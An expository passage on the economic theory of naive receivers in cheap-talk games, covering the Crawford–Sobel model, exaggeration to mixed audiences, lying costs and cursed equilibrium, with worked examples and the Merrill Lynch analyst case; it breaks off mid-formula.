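# Naive receivers in persuasion: what happens when a decision-maker takes a biased sender's message at face value

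## Senders, receivers and what it means to be naive

In the economic theory of communication, a naive receiver is a decision-maker who takes a message at face value even though the sender would gain from a decision other than the one that is best for the receiver. Economists model this as a game in which the sender knows a fact that the receiver needs and chooses what to say about it. The receiver hears the message and takes an action that affects them both. Examples include sellers and buyers, lobbyists and legislators, and teachers who write references and the employers who read them. A sophisticated receiver, unlike a naive one, considers what the sender hoped to achieve with the message and corrects for it.

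Share research during the dot-com boom is the usual example. From 1999 to 2001 Henry Blodget was the senior Internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, which advised investors on shares and also sold banking services to the companies that issued them. The firm rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Blodget in 2003. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, he gave no Internet stock a 4 or a 5 in that period, and the analysts' evaluations, and so their pay, took account of banking revenue from the sector. In January 2001 he began to cover GoTo.com, an online advertising company, rating it "neutral" for the coming year and "buy" for the longer term. The same day an institutional client wrote to ask what was so interesting about GoTo except the banking fees. Blodget replied, "nothin." Two months earlier a junior colleague had worried in an e-mail about a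 different sort of reader, an imaginary couple named John and Mary Smith, who were losing their retirement savings because the team did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief. Merrill Lynch settled the case against it without admitting or denying the allegations, as the SEC announced in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*.

The client and the Smiths saw the same ratings, but only the client adjusted for the analyst's interests, because the Smiths did not know they needed to.

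### The Crawford–Sobel game

The standard model of such an exchange comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Play runs in a fixed order. The sender observes the state x, a number that the receiver cannot see, and sends a message m. The receiver reads m and chooses an action y, also a number. Then both collect their payoffs, which in the version with quadratic losses are:

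- for the sender, −(y − x − b)²
- for the receiver, −(y − x)²

The receiver's best action is therefore y = x, while the sender would like y = x + b. Both sides know b, the sender's bias. Each party loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal, so one large miss hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Neither formula contains m, so the choice of message doesn't directly affect either party's loss. Economists call this cheap talk because of that and because nobody can check the message. In the GoTo case, x might be the number of shares a fully informed investor would hold, and b the extra shares the bank would like that investor to hold.

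Crawford and Sobel look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. In equilibrium the receiver does not know the state x but knows which messages the sender sends in each state. This knowledge makes the receiver sophisticated.

If the sender has any bias above zero, complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would report x + b and get exactly the action they wanted. A receiver who expected this would subtract b, the sender would then add 2b, and the adjustments would never end. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender instead divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval x lies in. This vagueness makes exaggeration risky because the next message up moves the receiver's action by a whole step, which may be further than the sender wants.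 Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

A small case shows the mechanics. Let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let b = 0.1. Suppose the sender says "low" when x is below some cut a and "high" when it is above. A receiver who hears "low" knows only that x lies between 0 and a, and does best at the midpoint, a/2. After "high" the best action is (a + 1)/2. The cut must sit where the sender is indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise a sender slightly to one side of it would switch. At x = a the sender's ideal action is a + 0.1, and indifference means that this point lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

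a + 0.1 = ½ · [a/2 + (a + 1)/2] = a/2 + 1/4

The solution is a = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees x = 0.3 would like the receiver to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions.

A third interval does not fit, because the same indifference condition makes every interval wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2. A receiver who knows only that x lies in an interval of width w loses w²/12 on average, so the expected loss is 0.3 · 0.3²/12 + 0.7 · 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. A receiver with no information would act at 0.5 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. The same calculation for other biases gives the following.

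| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit: the sender can reveal x exactly | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

The pattern agrees with two general results of Crawford and Sobel, which hold under some further assumptions. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer, and before the sender sees x, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Less informative equilibria also exist. In the least informative one, which economists call babbling, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. In the table's last row, it is the only equilibrium.

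The receiver's errors here do not favour the sender on average. After "high", x is as likely to lie below 0.65 as above it, so the errors cancel over many occasions. The conflict of interest only destroys information. This hurts the sender too, whose expected loss in the worked case is 0.031 plus b², or about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the receiver knew x. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call the bias self-defeating for this reason. They add that a bank whose clients were all sophisticated would want to separate its research from its investment banking even without a rule requiring it.

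### The receiver who believes what the message says

The result fails if the Smiths are the receivers. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, define the naive receiver by the rule y = m, meaning that the action equals the number in the message, whatever the sender's strategy. A sophisticated receiver instead chooses the average value of x across all the states in which this sender would have sent m. Naive receivers are not in equilibrium with the sender, because the sender adapts to their rule but they do not adapt to the sender's strategy. With b = 0.1, a sender who is sure of facing a naive receiver reports 0.5 when x is 0.4 and gets the action the sender wants, 0.5.

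The rule has two useful extensions. Kartik and colleagues call a receiver credulous if they fail to anticipate how the sender uses language in equilibrium and instead apply some fixed reading. That reading could be literal belief or a habit of discounting every claim slightly. For messages that state a range instead of a number, *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a credulous receiver as one who rules out everything outside the range and otherwise keeps the beliefs they started with.

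Under Sobel's definition, a single response may not reveal whether a receiver is naive. Suppose the sender in the worked case expresses "high" as "x is above 0.3". The sophisticated and credulous receivers both act at 0.65. Their responses differ when the sender's incentives change, because only the sophisticated receiver then interprets the same words differently. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, ran essentially this test on trading records from the New York Stock Exchange. Large traders discounted a favourable recommendation more heavily when the analyst was affiliated (the analyst's firm had a business tie to the company), but small traders did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

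Believing the literal message is only one way a receiver can overlook the sender's interests. On Merrill Lynch's scale a 2 meant "accumulate", with an expected rise of 10 to 20 per cent, and an investor who took the rating literally expected that rise. But in June 2000 an analyst on the team, writing to Blodget, described a 2-2 as "still our lowest rating". The team no longer used "accumulate" as the scale defined it, and only readers who knew the team's habits could tell what it meant.

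Naive receivers may also fail to draw inferences from what a sender leaves out. A junior analyst explained to a banking client that ratings ran from 1 to 5 "but we don't cover anything below a 3". To anyone who knew this, a company's absence from the list could be a bad sign. An investor who looked only at the published ratings would have missed that sign, even if they discounted every rating. This failure matters most under verifiable disclosure, where the sender can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. In that setting, a sophisticated receiver can make the sender reveal the truth by assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent.

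A receiver can also misjudge how the evidence was produced. According to the SEC, Merrill Lynch started coverage mainly of companies that were, or might become, banking clients. A banker wrote that the plan for GoTo had been to publish the more favourable of two candidate ratings "as soon as the stock hit $10". The stock traded above $10 the following week, and the report came out with that rating. A reader who assumes that such reports cover a fair sample of companies, and that their timing doesn't depend on the stock price, will be misled even if every sentence in them is true. In the extreme case, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion, the sender designs the evidence before anyone knows the facts.

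These failures need not occur together. A shopper may disbelieve every advertising slogan and still never wonder which test results the manufacturer left out.

### Partial naivety

Full sophistication is hard for people to achieve. Babichenko and colleagues proved that when a cheap-talk game has many states and many actions, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some equilibrium serves the receiver better than babbling, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, reviews experiments on how people reason in unfamiliar games and concludes that they avoid equilibrium reasoning in all but the simplest ones. Instead, they start from a naive picture of the other player and improve on it in a small number of steps that varies from person to person.

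Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. For communication Crawford starts the ladder at literal meaning, on the ground that people who hear a message, even one from an enemy, first try to understand what it says and only then think about motives. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects belief and so reports x + b. A level-1 receiver expects a level-1 sender and subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction and adds 2b, a level-2 receiver takes off 2b, and so on up. Everyone above level 0 responds sensibly to what they expect of the other side. Their only fault is that the expectation may be wrong. With x = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the receiver ends up at these actions:

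| | Level-0 sender reports 0.4 | Level-1 sender reports 0.5 | Level-2 sender reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 receiver | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Level-1 receiver | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Level-2 receiver | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The receiver gets the state right only when the levels match. Above the diagonal, the sender is a step or two ahead and the receiver's action is too high. Below it, the receiver is too suspicious, and a level-2 receiver who meets an honest sender is off by as much as a fully credulous receiver who meets a level-2 exaggerator. Crawford illustrates excessive suspicion with a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The fleeing general Cao Cao sees campfires along one of two roads, takes them for a bluff and chooses that road. He rides into an ambush, because the enemy had expected him to disbelieve the fires and was waiting where they burned.

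Cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, introduced, describes a different weakness. A cursed player predicts correctly how often others will take each action but underrates how far those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures the error. When a cursed player sees somebody act, their belief about what that person knows is a weighted average:

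cursed belief = (1 − χ) · correct inference + χ · belief before seeing the action

At χ = 0 the player is fully rational. At χ = 1 the player learns nothing from what others do.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate cursedness with a used car priced at $1,000. Half of such cars are lemons, worth nothing to anybody, and half are good ones, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which kind the car is, and both say at the same moment whether they want to trade. Only a seller with a lemon will accept $1,000, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer knows that sellers agree half the time but underestimates how closely agreement is tied to having a lemon, and χ measures the degree of this error from 0 to 1. This buyer puts the chance of a good car, given a sale, at (1 − χ) · 0 + χ · ½ = χ/2, and so values the car at $1,500χ. A buyer with χ above 2/3 therefore agrees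 to trade, and any car they get is a lemon.

In the Crawford–Sobel game, cursedness has the opposite effect to credulity, though the two are easily confused. In the worked case, a sophisticated receiver who hears "high" acts at 0.65. A cursed receiver with χ = ½ gives half the weight to the uninformed guess of 0.5 and acts at 0.575, underreacting to a message that a credulous receiver would overreact to. Cursedness is most useful for explaining how receivers respond to silence and selected evidence. Eyster and Rabin apply it to politicians who may reveal or conceal their past. Rational voters would assume the worst of a candidate who says nothing, but cursed voters may not, because they suppose that good candidates often keep quiet too.

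They also fitted the model to data from a range of experiments. Except in one condition of one experiment, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality. They concede that the concept makes unrealistic predictions in some settings, and that its implications can depend on seemingly artificial choices about how to write the game down.

### Trust that is not naive

Believing a message is often the right thing to do. When b = 0, the sender and receiver want the same outcome, and in the most informative equilibrium the sender tells the truth and the receiver acts on it. Sobel proves that when interests coincide completely, no message sent in equilibrium leaves the receiver worse off than another available message would have. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice exactly behaves as a naive receiver would and makes no mistake.

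A receiver can be justified in believing a sender who may be biased. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which the receiver does not know whether the sender has an upward bias or none. In equilibrium, the receiver can take low reports as exact, because a sender who wants a high action would not send them. Had Blodget rated an Internet stock a 5, his readers would have had good reason to believe him. Legal penalties, the cost of fabricating evidence and conscience also give receivers some reason to believe a sender, because they discourage lies, especially large ones.

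Justified trust differs from naivety because it rests on the receiver's view of the sender's interests or record, and the receiver stops trusting the sender if that view no longer supports it. A naive receiver has no such view and is sometimes right by luck.

### Deception and lost information

Sobel counts a message as a lie if its accepted meaning is false, however the audience interprets it. Deception depends instead on what the audience comes to believe. Sellers who overpraise their goods to buyers who expect it are lying but deceive nobody, and this is usually called puffery. A true signal can also deceive, as when Cao Cao's pursuer used one to mislead him.

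Kartik and colleagues use "deception" only for inducing a false belief through communication and exploiting it. They distinguish this from withholding information, which leaves the other side's belief imprecise but not incorrect. Both appear in the worked case. The sophisticated receiver who hears "high" believes that x lies between 0.3 and 1, which is true but not very helpful. The naive receiver who hears 0.5 when x is 0.4 holds a false belief that suits the sender. Over a thousand repetitions of the game, the sophisticated receiver's errors average out to nothing, while the naive receiver's errors consistently favor the sender.

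Sobel defines deception more broadly. He calls a message deceptive if the sender could have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth with another one, so even a fully rational receiver can be deceived. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying naive receivers because it identifies the harm that better reasoning by the receiver could prevent. But Sobel's analysis shows that individual messages can still hurt a sophisticated receiver, even though such a receiver is not misled on average. In the worked case, when x = 0.35, the sender says "high" and the receiver acts at 0.65, missing by 0.30. If the sender had said "low", the receiver would have acted at 0.15 and missed by only 0.20. "Low" would also have led to a smaller miss in every other state between 0.3 and 0.4, a range that occurs one time in ten. The receiver may know all this but can avoid it only by ignoring the sender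 altogether, which would raise the expected loss from 0.031 to 0.083.

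## How exaggeration works on a receiver who believes it

A sender who reports x + b to a receiver who is certainly naive is limited only by the end of the scale. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, b is 0.1, and even a naive receiver knows that nothing above 1 is possible. When x is above 0.9, the sender wants an action above 1 but can only send the message 1. Ottaviani and Squintani observe that the outcome is the same as if the receiver had delegated the decision to the sender, requiring only that the action stay on the scale. For example, an investor who follows an analyst's ratings exactly is in effect letting the analyst's bank manage the portfolio.

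Most audiences include both naive and sophisticated receivers, and the sender cannot tell which are which. Let α, the naive share, be the fraction of receivers who are naive. The sender exaggerates more to a mixed audience than to an entirely naive one, even though some receivers will see through the exaggeration.

### A mixed audience

Kartik and colleagues begin with a sender who cares only about the average response. A share analyst is roughly in this position, because the share price depends on total demand and which clients buy makes little difference. For now, the scale has no upper limit.

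Suppose that the sender follows some rule under which every state has its own message and higher states have higher messages. Sophisticated receivers know the rule and can run it backwards. Write r(m) for the state that they recover from the message m. They act at r(m), while naive receivers act at m, so the average action is (1 − α) · r(m) + α · m. The sender's loss is the squared distance between this average and x + b:

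[(1 − α) · r(m) + α · m − x − b]²

At the best message, a small change in m makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to m is zero:

2 · [(1 − α) · r(m) + α · m − x − b] · [(1 − α) · r′(m) + α] = 0

Here r′(m) is the rate at which sophisticated receivers raise their action as the message rises. It is positive, since higher messages come from higher states. The last bracket is therefore positive too, and the first one must be zero. In equilibrium the sophisticated receivers decode correctly, so r(m) = x. Putting this in gives

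(1 − α) · x + α · m = x + b, and so **m = x + b/α**.

When α = 1, the formula reduces to x + b. With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the message is x + 0.2, so if x is 0.5, the sender reports 0.7. Naive receivers act at 0.7, sophisticated receivers subtract 0.2 and act at 0.5, and the average action is 0.6, which is what the sender wants. Because sophisticated receivers still act at x, the sender has to move the naive half by 2b to move the average by b. If only a quarter of the audience were naive, the sender would have to move them by 4b, to x + 0.4.

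Kartik and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which the message rises smoothly with the state and reveals it. In it, the sender gets the ideal average in every state, whatever α is, even though part of the audience knows the truth. The sophisticated receivers also learn x exactly, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's theory they would learn only an interval containing it.

Exact revelation becomes possible because naive receivers act on the literal number they are told, so a sender can influence their action by changing that number. In pure cheap talk, by contrast, "low" and "high" could swap meanings without affecting the outcome.

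Habitual caution does not help a receiver much if the sender knows the habit. Suppose the naive half of the audience always subtracts 0.05 from any claim. The sender then reports x + 0.25, and these receivers still end up believing x + 0.2.

### One receiver who may be naive

An estate agent who forecasts the future price of a house to a single buyer is in a different position. The buyer is naive with probability α and sophisticated with probability 1 − α, and the agent does not know which. There is no average for the agent to steer. One of two actions will happen, and the expected loss is

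(1 − α) · (r(m) − x − b)² + α · (m − x − b)²

Setting the derivative to zero, and dividing by 2, gives

(1 − α) · (r(m) − x − b) · r′(m) + α · (m − x − b) = 0

Again r(m) = x in equilibrium. If the agent adds the same amount in every state, the sophisticated buyer subtracts that amount, so r′(m) = 1. The condition becomes α · (m − x − b) = (1 − α) · b, which again gives m = x + b/α.

The agent sends the same message but stops inflating at that point for a different reason. With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the sophisticated buyer acts at x, which is 0.1 below the agent's ideal, and the naive buyer acts at x + 0.2, which is 0.1 above it. A slightly higher claim would bring the sophisticated buyer closer to the ideal, because that buyer still subtracts only 0.2, but it would push the naive buyer further past it. At x + 0.2 these two effects balance, and the agent's expected loss is at its minimum of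 0.0100. Raising or lowering the claim by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0101.

In the Crawford–Sobel game, honesty is ruled out because the receiver discounts the sender's exaggeration and the sender responds by exaggerating more, without end. Here the exaggeration stops at b/α, because a naive receiver might believe a larger one.

The agent does worse by being honest, because a sophisticated buyer who expects 0.2 of inflation will subtract it from a truthful report as well. If the agent reports x, the naive buyer acts at x and the sophisticated buyer at x − 0.2. The agent's expected loss is then 0.05, five times the loss from the usual exaggeration.

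With a single receiver, the sender has an expected loss that it did not have with a population, equal to b² · (1/α − 1). This is 0.01 in the example and 0.09 if α is only 0.1. The agent wants something in between, but the buyer might go too far or not far enough, and the agent loses in both cases even if the two average out to its ideal. A large audience does not always remove this loss. In Zhou's *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers* (2022), the advertiser speaks to a mass of consumers but suffers a separate loss for each one whose action misses the advertiser's ideal, so the algebra is the same as for a single buyer. The population result requires a sender who does not mind some people doing too much and others too little.

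If x cannot fall below 0, Kartik and colleagues favour the equilibrium in which a sender at x = 0 exaggerates only by b, as they would if the sophisticated receiver already knew the state. Exaggeration then rises quickly towards b/α as x increases. With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, it starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.19 by x = 0.14. Ottaviani and Squintani instead keep exaggeration at b/α down to x = 0. To support this, they assume that a sophisticated receiver who hears an unexpectedly low number concludes that the state is the highest possible, which is implausible.

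### When the scale runs out

Marks, star ratings and Merrill Lynch's five-point scale have a maximum, unlike price forecasts. Ottaviani and Squintani analyze a scale with a maximum for the single receiver, assuming that x is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. They also assume that a naive receiver treats any message above the maximum as the maximum.

With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the message x + 0.2 would exceed 1 once x passed 0.8. The sender stops sending a different message for each state slightly before that, at x = 0.76, and sends 1 for every higher state. The naive receiver then takes action 1, while the sophisticated receiver, who can tell only that x lies between 0.76 and 1, takes action 0.88.

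As in the Crawford–Sobel game, the cut is the state at which the sender is indifferent between two messages. Here the cut is 0.76 and the messages are 0.96 and 1. A sender who sees 0.76 would like the action 0.86. The message 0.96 leads to the action 0.96 if the receiver believes it and 0.76 if the receiver corrects for the exaggeration. Both are 0.1 away from 0.86, so the expected squared loss is 0.01. The message 1 leads to 1 or 0.88, which are 0.14 and 0.02 away. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss is the average of 0.0196 and 0.0004, which is also 0.01. Messages between 0.96 and 1 go unused.

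Repeating the calculation for other shares of naive receivers, still with b = 0.1, shows that the exact part of the language shrinks as the share falls.

| Naive share α | Inflation b/α | Highest state with its own message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

When α falls below 1/4, the block at the top splits into two intervals, and below 1/12 it splits into three. Each interval has its own message very close to the maximum. At α = 0.1, even a sender who sees x = 0 would have to report 1, so an equilibrium of this kind cannot exist.

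The ceiling matters more when the bias, b, is large relative to the length of the scale. For α = 0.5, the block at the top is 2.4b wide. If b = 0.1, that is 24 per cent of a scale from 0 to 1, but 2.4 per cent of a scale from 0 to 10. Ottaviani and Squintani acknowledge that their naive receivers are not completely naive, since they reject impossible claims. A receiver who accepted a claim of 1.2 on a scale that stops at 1 would restore full revelation for everybody else.

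### A conscience does similar work

Naive receivers restrain a sender because overstatement has consequences that the sender dislikes. Penalties and conscience can do the same. Suppose that every receiver is sophisticated but the sender loses k · (m − x)² by reporting m when the truth is x. Raising the message slightly moves the receiver's action closer to the sender's ideal, which benefits the sender at the rate 2b, but increases this loss at the rate 2k · (m − x). The two rates are equal when m = x + b/k. Kartik and colleagues find that, on a scale that starts at 0, the message equals the truth at x = 0 and approaches x + b/k as x rises.

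Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, shows that a possibly naive receiver is a special case of such a cost. Take the sender's expected loss in the estate agent's problem and divide it by 1 − α. This does not change which message is best. What remains is the loss from a sophisticated receiver plus a charge that depends on the message, with weight

k = α/(1 − α)

An even chance of naivety therefore corresponds to k = 1, and a one-in-ten chance to k = 1/9. The equivalence is only formal, because the sender's penalty is smallest at the truth when the sender dislikes lying, but at x + b when the receiver is naive, since that is the number the sender would most like a naive receiver to believe. The sender then adds b/k to x + b, for a total exaggeration of b + b/k = b/α. So a sender with a very strong aversion to lying is nearly honest, while a sender whose audience is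 almost entirely naive still reports close to x + b.

The difference also shows up at the top of the scale. For b = 0.1 and a lying cost of k = 1, solving Kartik's conditions puts the cut at about x = 0.86, compared with 0.76 when the restraint comes from an even chance of naivety. The cut is higher with a lying cost because the sender exaggerates less and so reaches the top of the scale at a larger x.

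Kartik proves that on a bounded scale, the sender never reveals every state, no matter how high the lying cost. To distinguish each state from those below it, the sender has to overclaim a little, and in the highest state there is nothing higher to claim. The sender therefore reveals low states but groups high states together on the top messages. Lying costs can still make some communication possible where cheap talk allows none. With x uniform on [0, 1], some information gets through for any b below k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 for cheap talk.

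### When naive receivers are rare

The formula b/α gives strange results as α shrinks. On an unbounded scale, sophisticated receivers learn x exactly for any α above zero, but at α = 0 they can learn no more than an interval. With b = 0.1 and one naive receiver in a thousand, the sender overstates by 100, a thousand times the bias, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing such a claim. Kartik and colleagues recognise this in technical terms, noting that if there is some level naive receivers will never believe, the scale is effectively bounded above.

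The transition is more sensible on a bounded scale. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) considers a game in which the receiver may be naive and the sender may be honest, reporting x whatever the consequences. As the probabilities of both approach zero, the equilibrium approaches the most informative one that Crawford and Sobel found, except that a strategic sender uses only the top messages. For b = 0.1, the equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.3. A strategic sender makes a claim at the top of the scale whether x is 0.1 or 0.9, and sophisticated receivers learn only from which of the top claims the sender chooses.

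Chen finds that when some senders are honest, a sophisticated receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. This makes sense if exaggerators favour the bolder claim, because the more modest claim is then more likely to have come from an honest sender and deserves more belief.

Analysts of cheap talk usually pick the most informative equilibrium for convenience. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a reason for that choice. An equilibrium passes the paper's test if a sender who sees the lowest state would not gain by proving it. With b = 0.1, that sender wants the action 0.1. The babbling equilibrium fails because it gives the sender 0.5, and proving that x = 0 would bring the action 0, which is much closer to 0.1. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives the sender 0.15, which is closer still. Chen and colleagues show that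 a small chance of honest senders and naive receivers leaves only equilibria that pass, provided that senders never send lower messages in higher states. They get the same result from a lying cost that shrinks to zero, if the receiver also never responds to a higher message with a lower action. Under a regularity condition that holds in the worked case, only the most informative equilibrium passes.

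Even so, inflated language is not inevitable. For small α, Ottaviani and Squintani construct another equilibrium, in which the sender reports each interval by naming the receiver's best action for it. In the worked case, the sender would say 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". Naive and sophisticated receivers would then act the same way, and the sender would deceive nobody. To keep the sender from saying 0.7 instead of 0.65, sophisticated receivers would have to take the higher number as a sign of a lower state, by just enough to cancel its effect on naive receivers. Ottaviani and Squintani call such beliefs somewhat implausible, and the inflated equilibrium on an unbounded scale does not need them.

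### What each side has to know

To decode the message x + b/α, a sophisticated receiver needs to know both the bias b and the naive share α, and small mistakes about either can lead to large errors in the action. Suppose the true values are b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, so the sender inflates by 0.2. A receiver who thinks the bias is 0.05 subtracts only 0.1, and the resulting action is 0.1 too high. That is twice the error about the bias, and with α = 0.1 it would be ten times the error. A receiver who gets the bias right but thinks the naive share is 0.25 subtracts 0.4, and the action is 0.2 too low. A real sceptic with a rough idea of the analyst's motives will therefore not be exactly right in every state, as the theory's sophisticated receiver is.

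Kartik and colleagues point out that in the Morgan–Stocken model, where the receiver is unsure whether the sender is biased, full revelation is impossible even on a scale with no upper limit. A high number might be an honest report of a high state or an inflated report of a lower one.

The sender can be wrong about α and still reveal the truth. Kartik and colleagues note that the receiver need not be naive, as long as the sender believes that this is possible. Suppose the sender thinks that half the audience is naive, when in fact nobody is. If the audience understands this, the sender says x + 0.2, everybody subtracts 0.2, and everybody acts at x.

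Zhou lets an advertiser pay to raise α by making more consumers naive, for instance by hiding the advertisement inside a film. The result depends on whether sophisticated consumers can see how much the advertiser has done. If they can, an equilibrium with full revelation may exist on a scale with no top. The advertiser raises α until the benefit of one more naive consumer equals the cost, and Zhou's construction works only if more than half of the audience ends up naive.

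If consumers cannot see how many of them are naive, the equilibrium collapses. Suppose sophisticated consumers believe that α is 0.5 and subtract 0.2 from every claim. An advertiser who secretly creates no naive consumers saves the expense and can claim x + 0.3. Everyone then subtracts 0.2 and acts at x + 0.1, the advertiser's ideal. Only the presence of naive consumers had limited exaggeration, so the advertiser gains by secretly creating none. Sophisticated consumers foresee this, and the advertiser's claims can no longer reveal x exactly.

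### Exaggeration without an upward bias

So far the sender has wanted a higher action by a fixed amount. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a motive to exaggerate from the fact that people listen to more than one speaker. Each person in the model holds an opinion x between −1 and 1, where 0 is neutral, and broadcasts one message to an audience. Listeners average their old opinion with the messages of everyone they follow. The speaker wants the listeners to end up agreeing with x.

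A listener who gives the speaker's message a weight of 1/4 moves only a quarter of the way toward it. If the listener's other inputs are neutral as far as the speaker can predict, a speaker who wants the listener to end up at x would like the message to be taken as 4x. Munif and colleagues call this multiplier the exaggeration factor, ξ. When all listeners give the message the same weight w, ξ is 1/w. When the weights differ, ξ is the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Speakers therefore exaggerate more when listeners give their messages less weight.

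The gap between what the speaker wants believed and the truth is (ξ − 1) · x. Unlike b, this gap points away from neutral on both sides of 0, grows with the strength of the opinion, and is zero when x = 0.

Suppose first that every listener is naive. With ξ = 4, a speaker whose opinion is x reports 4x, up to the scale's maximum of 1. The speaker therefore reports an opinion of 0.1 as 0.4 and any opinion above 0.25 as 1. A sender who adds a fixed amount and faces only naive receivers has its signal capped in the same way, but here the speaker multiplies instead of adding. The b/α kind of overshoot doesn't occur, because there are no sophisticated listeners to compensate for.

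If instead every listener is sophisticated, the same motive to exaggerate means that a speaker can reveal only which interval their opinion falls in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. With ξ = 4 and opinions spread evenly over the scale, the three-interval equilibrium has cuts at −1/15 and 1/15. A speaker can convey "against", "neutral" or "for", but listeners can't distinguish an opinion of 0.07 from one of 0.9. A constant bias limits the number of intervals, but here equilibria exist with any number, because a speaker close to neutral has almost no reason to exaggerate. The extra intervals are all close to 0, however, and the outermost cuts are never more than about 0.07 from it. Listeners who believe everything hear opinions at four times their strength, but unlike sophisticated listeners, they can tell 0.1 from 0.2.

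## Who gains and who loses from credulity

When the scale has no upper limit, the sender reports x + b/α. Sophisticated receivers subtract b/α and lose nothing. Naive receivers choose an action that is b/α too high, and each loses b²/α². *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000), an early version of the model, multiplies this loss by the naive share, α, to get an average loss of b²/α across the audience. A sender who faces one receiver of unknown type expects to lose (1 − α)b²/α.

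When b = 0.1 and every receiver is naive, each receiver loses 0.01 and the sender loses nothing. If only half are naive, each naive receiver loses 0.04, four times as much. The average loss over the whole audience is then 0.02, and the sender expects to lose 0.01.

The total error doesn't change, though. Suppose the bias amounts to ten surplus shares per investor. If all 100 investors are naive, each buys ten too many, or 1,000 in all. If only 50 are naive, the sender inflates twice as much and each of the 50 buys twenty too many, again 1,000 in all. The average loss across the 100 investors still doubles, because the model squares each person's error and the same total is now split among half as many people.

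Sophisticated receivers benefit when some receivers are naive, because otherwise the sender would reveal only which interval x lies in. The table shows the size of this benefit by giving expected losses for b = 0.1 when x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its last row is the two-interval Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

| Naive share α | Naive receiver | Sophisticated receiver | Average receiver | Sender facing one receiver |
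|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | – | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 0 | – | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

Information destruction is the loss that remains even if a receiver interprets the message perfectly, so it equals the sophisticated receiver's loss. The rest of the naive receiver's loss is exploitation, which better reasoning would have avoided. Exploitation accounts for nearly all of the naive receiver's loss of 0.035 when half the audience is naive, while the entire loss of 0.031 is information destruction when nobody is.

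Everyone in the table, including the sender, does worse as the share of naive receivers falls. Each naive receiver would still rather be sophisticated, but would like the others to stay naive.

The top of the scale partly protects naive receivers because it limits how far the sender can mislead them. With α = 0.5, they lose 0.019 on average in the block of states at the top and 0.04 below it. Ottaviani and Squintani find that a longer scale with the same bias makes this block a smaller share of the whole, which hurts naive receivers and helps sophisticated ones.

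### An audience of believers

Surprisingly, a wholly naive audience loses less than a wholly sophisticated one when the sender knows which it faces. The average losses, in the first and last rows of the table, are 0.009 and 0.031. Naive receivers always err in the same direction, but never by more than 0.1, and their action rises with the state over almost the whole scale. Sophisticated receivers are right on average, but seven times in ten they hear "high" and learn only that x lies between 0.3 and 1. Their typical error is then about 0.2.

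This is no accident of the numbers. In an equilibrium with N intervals, the sophisticated receiver's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

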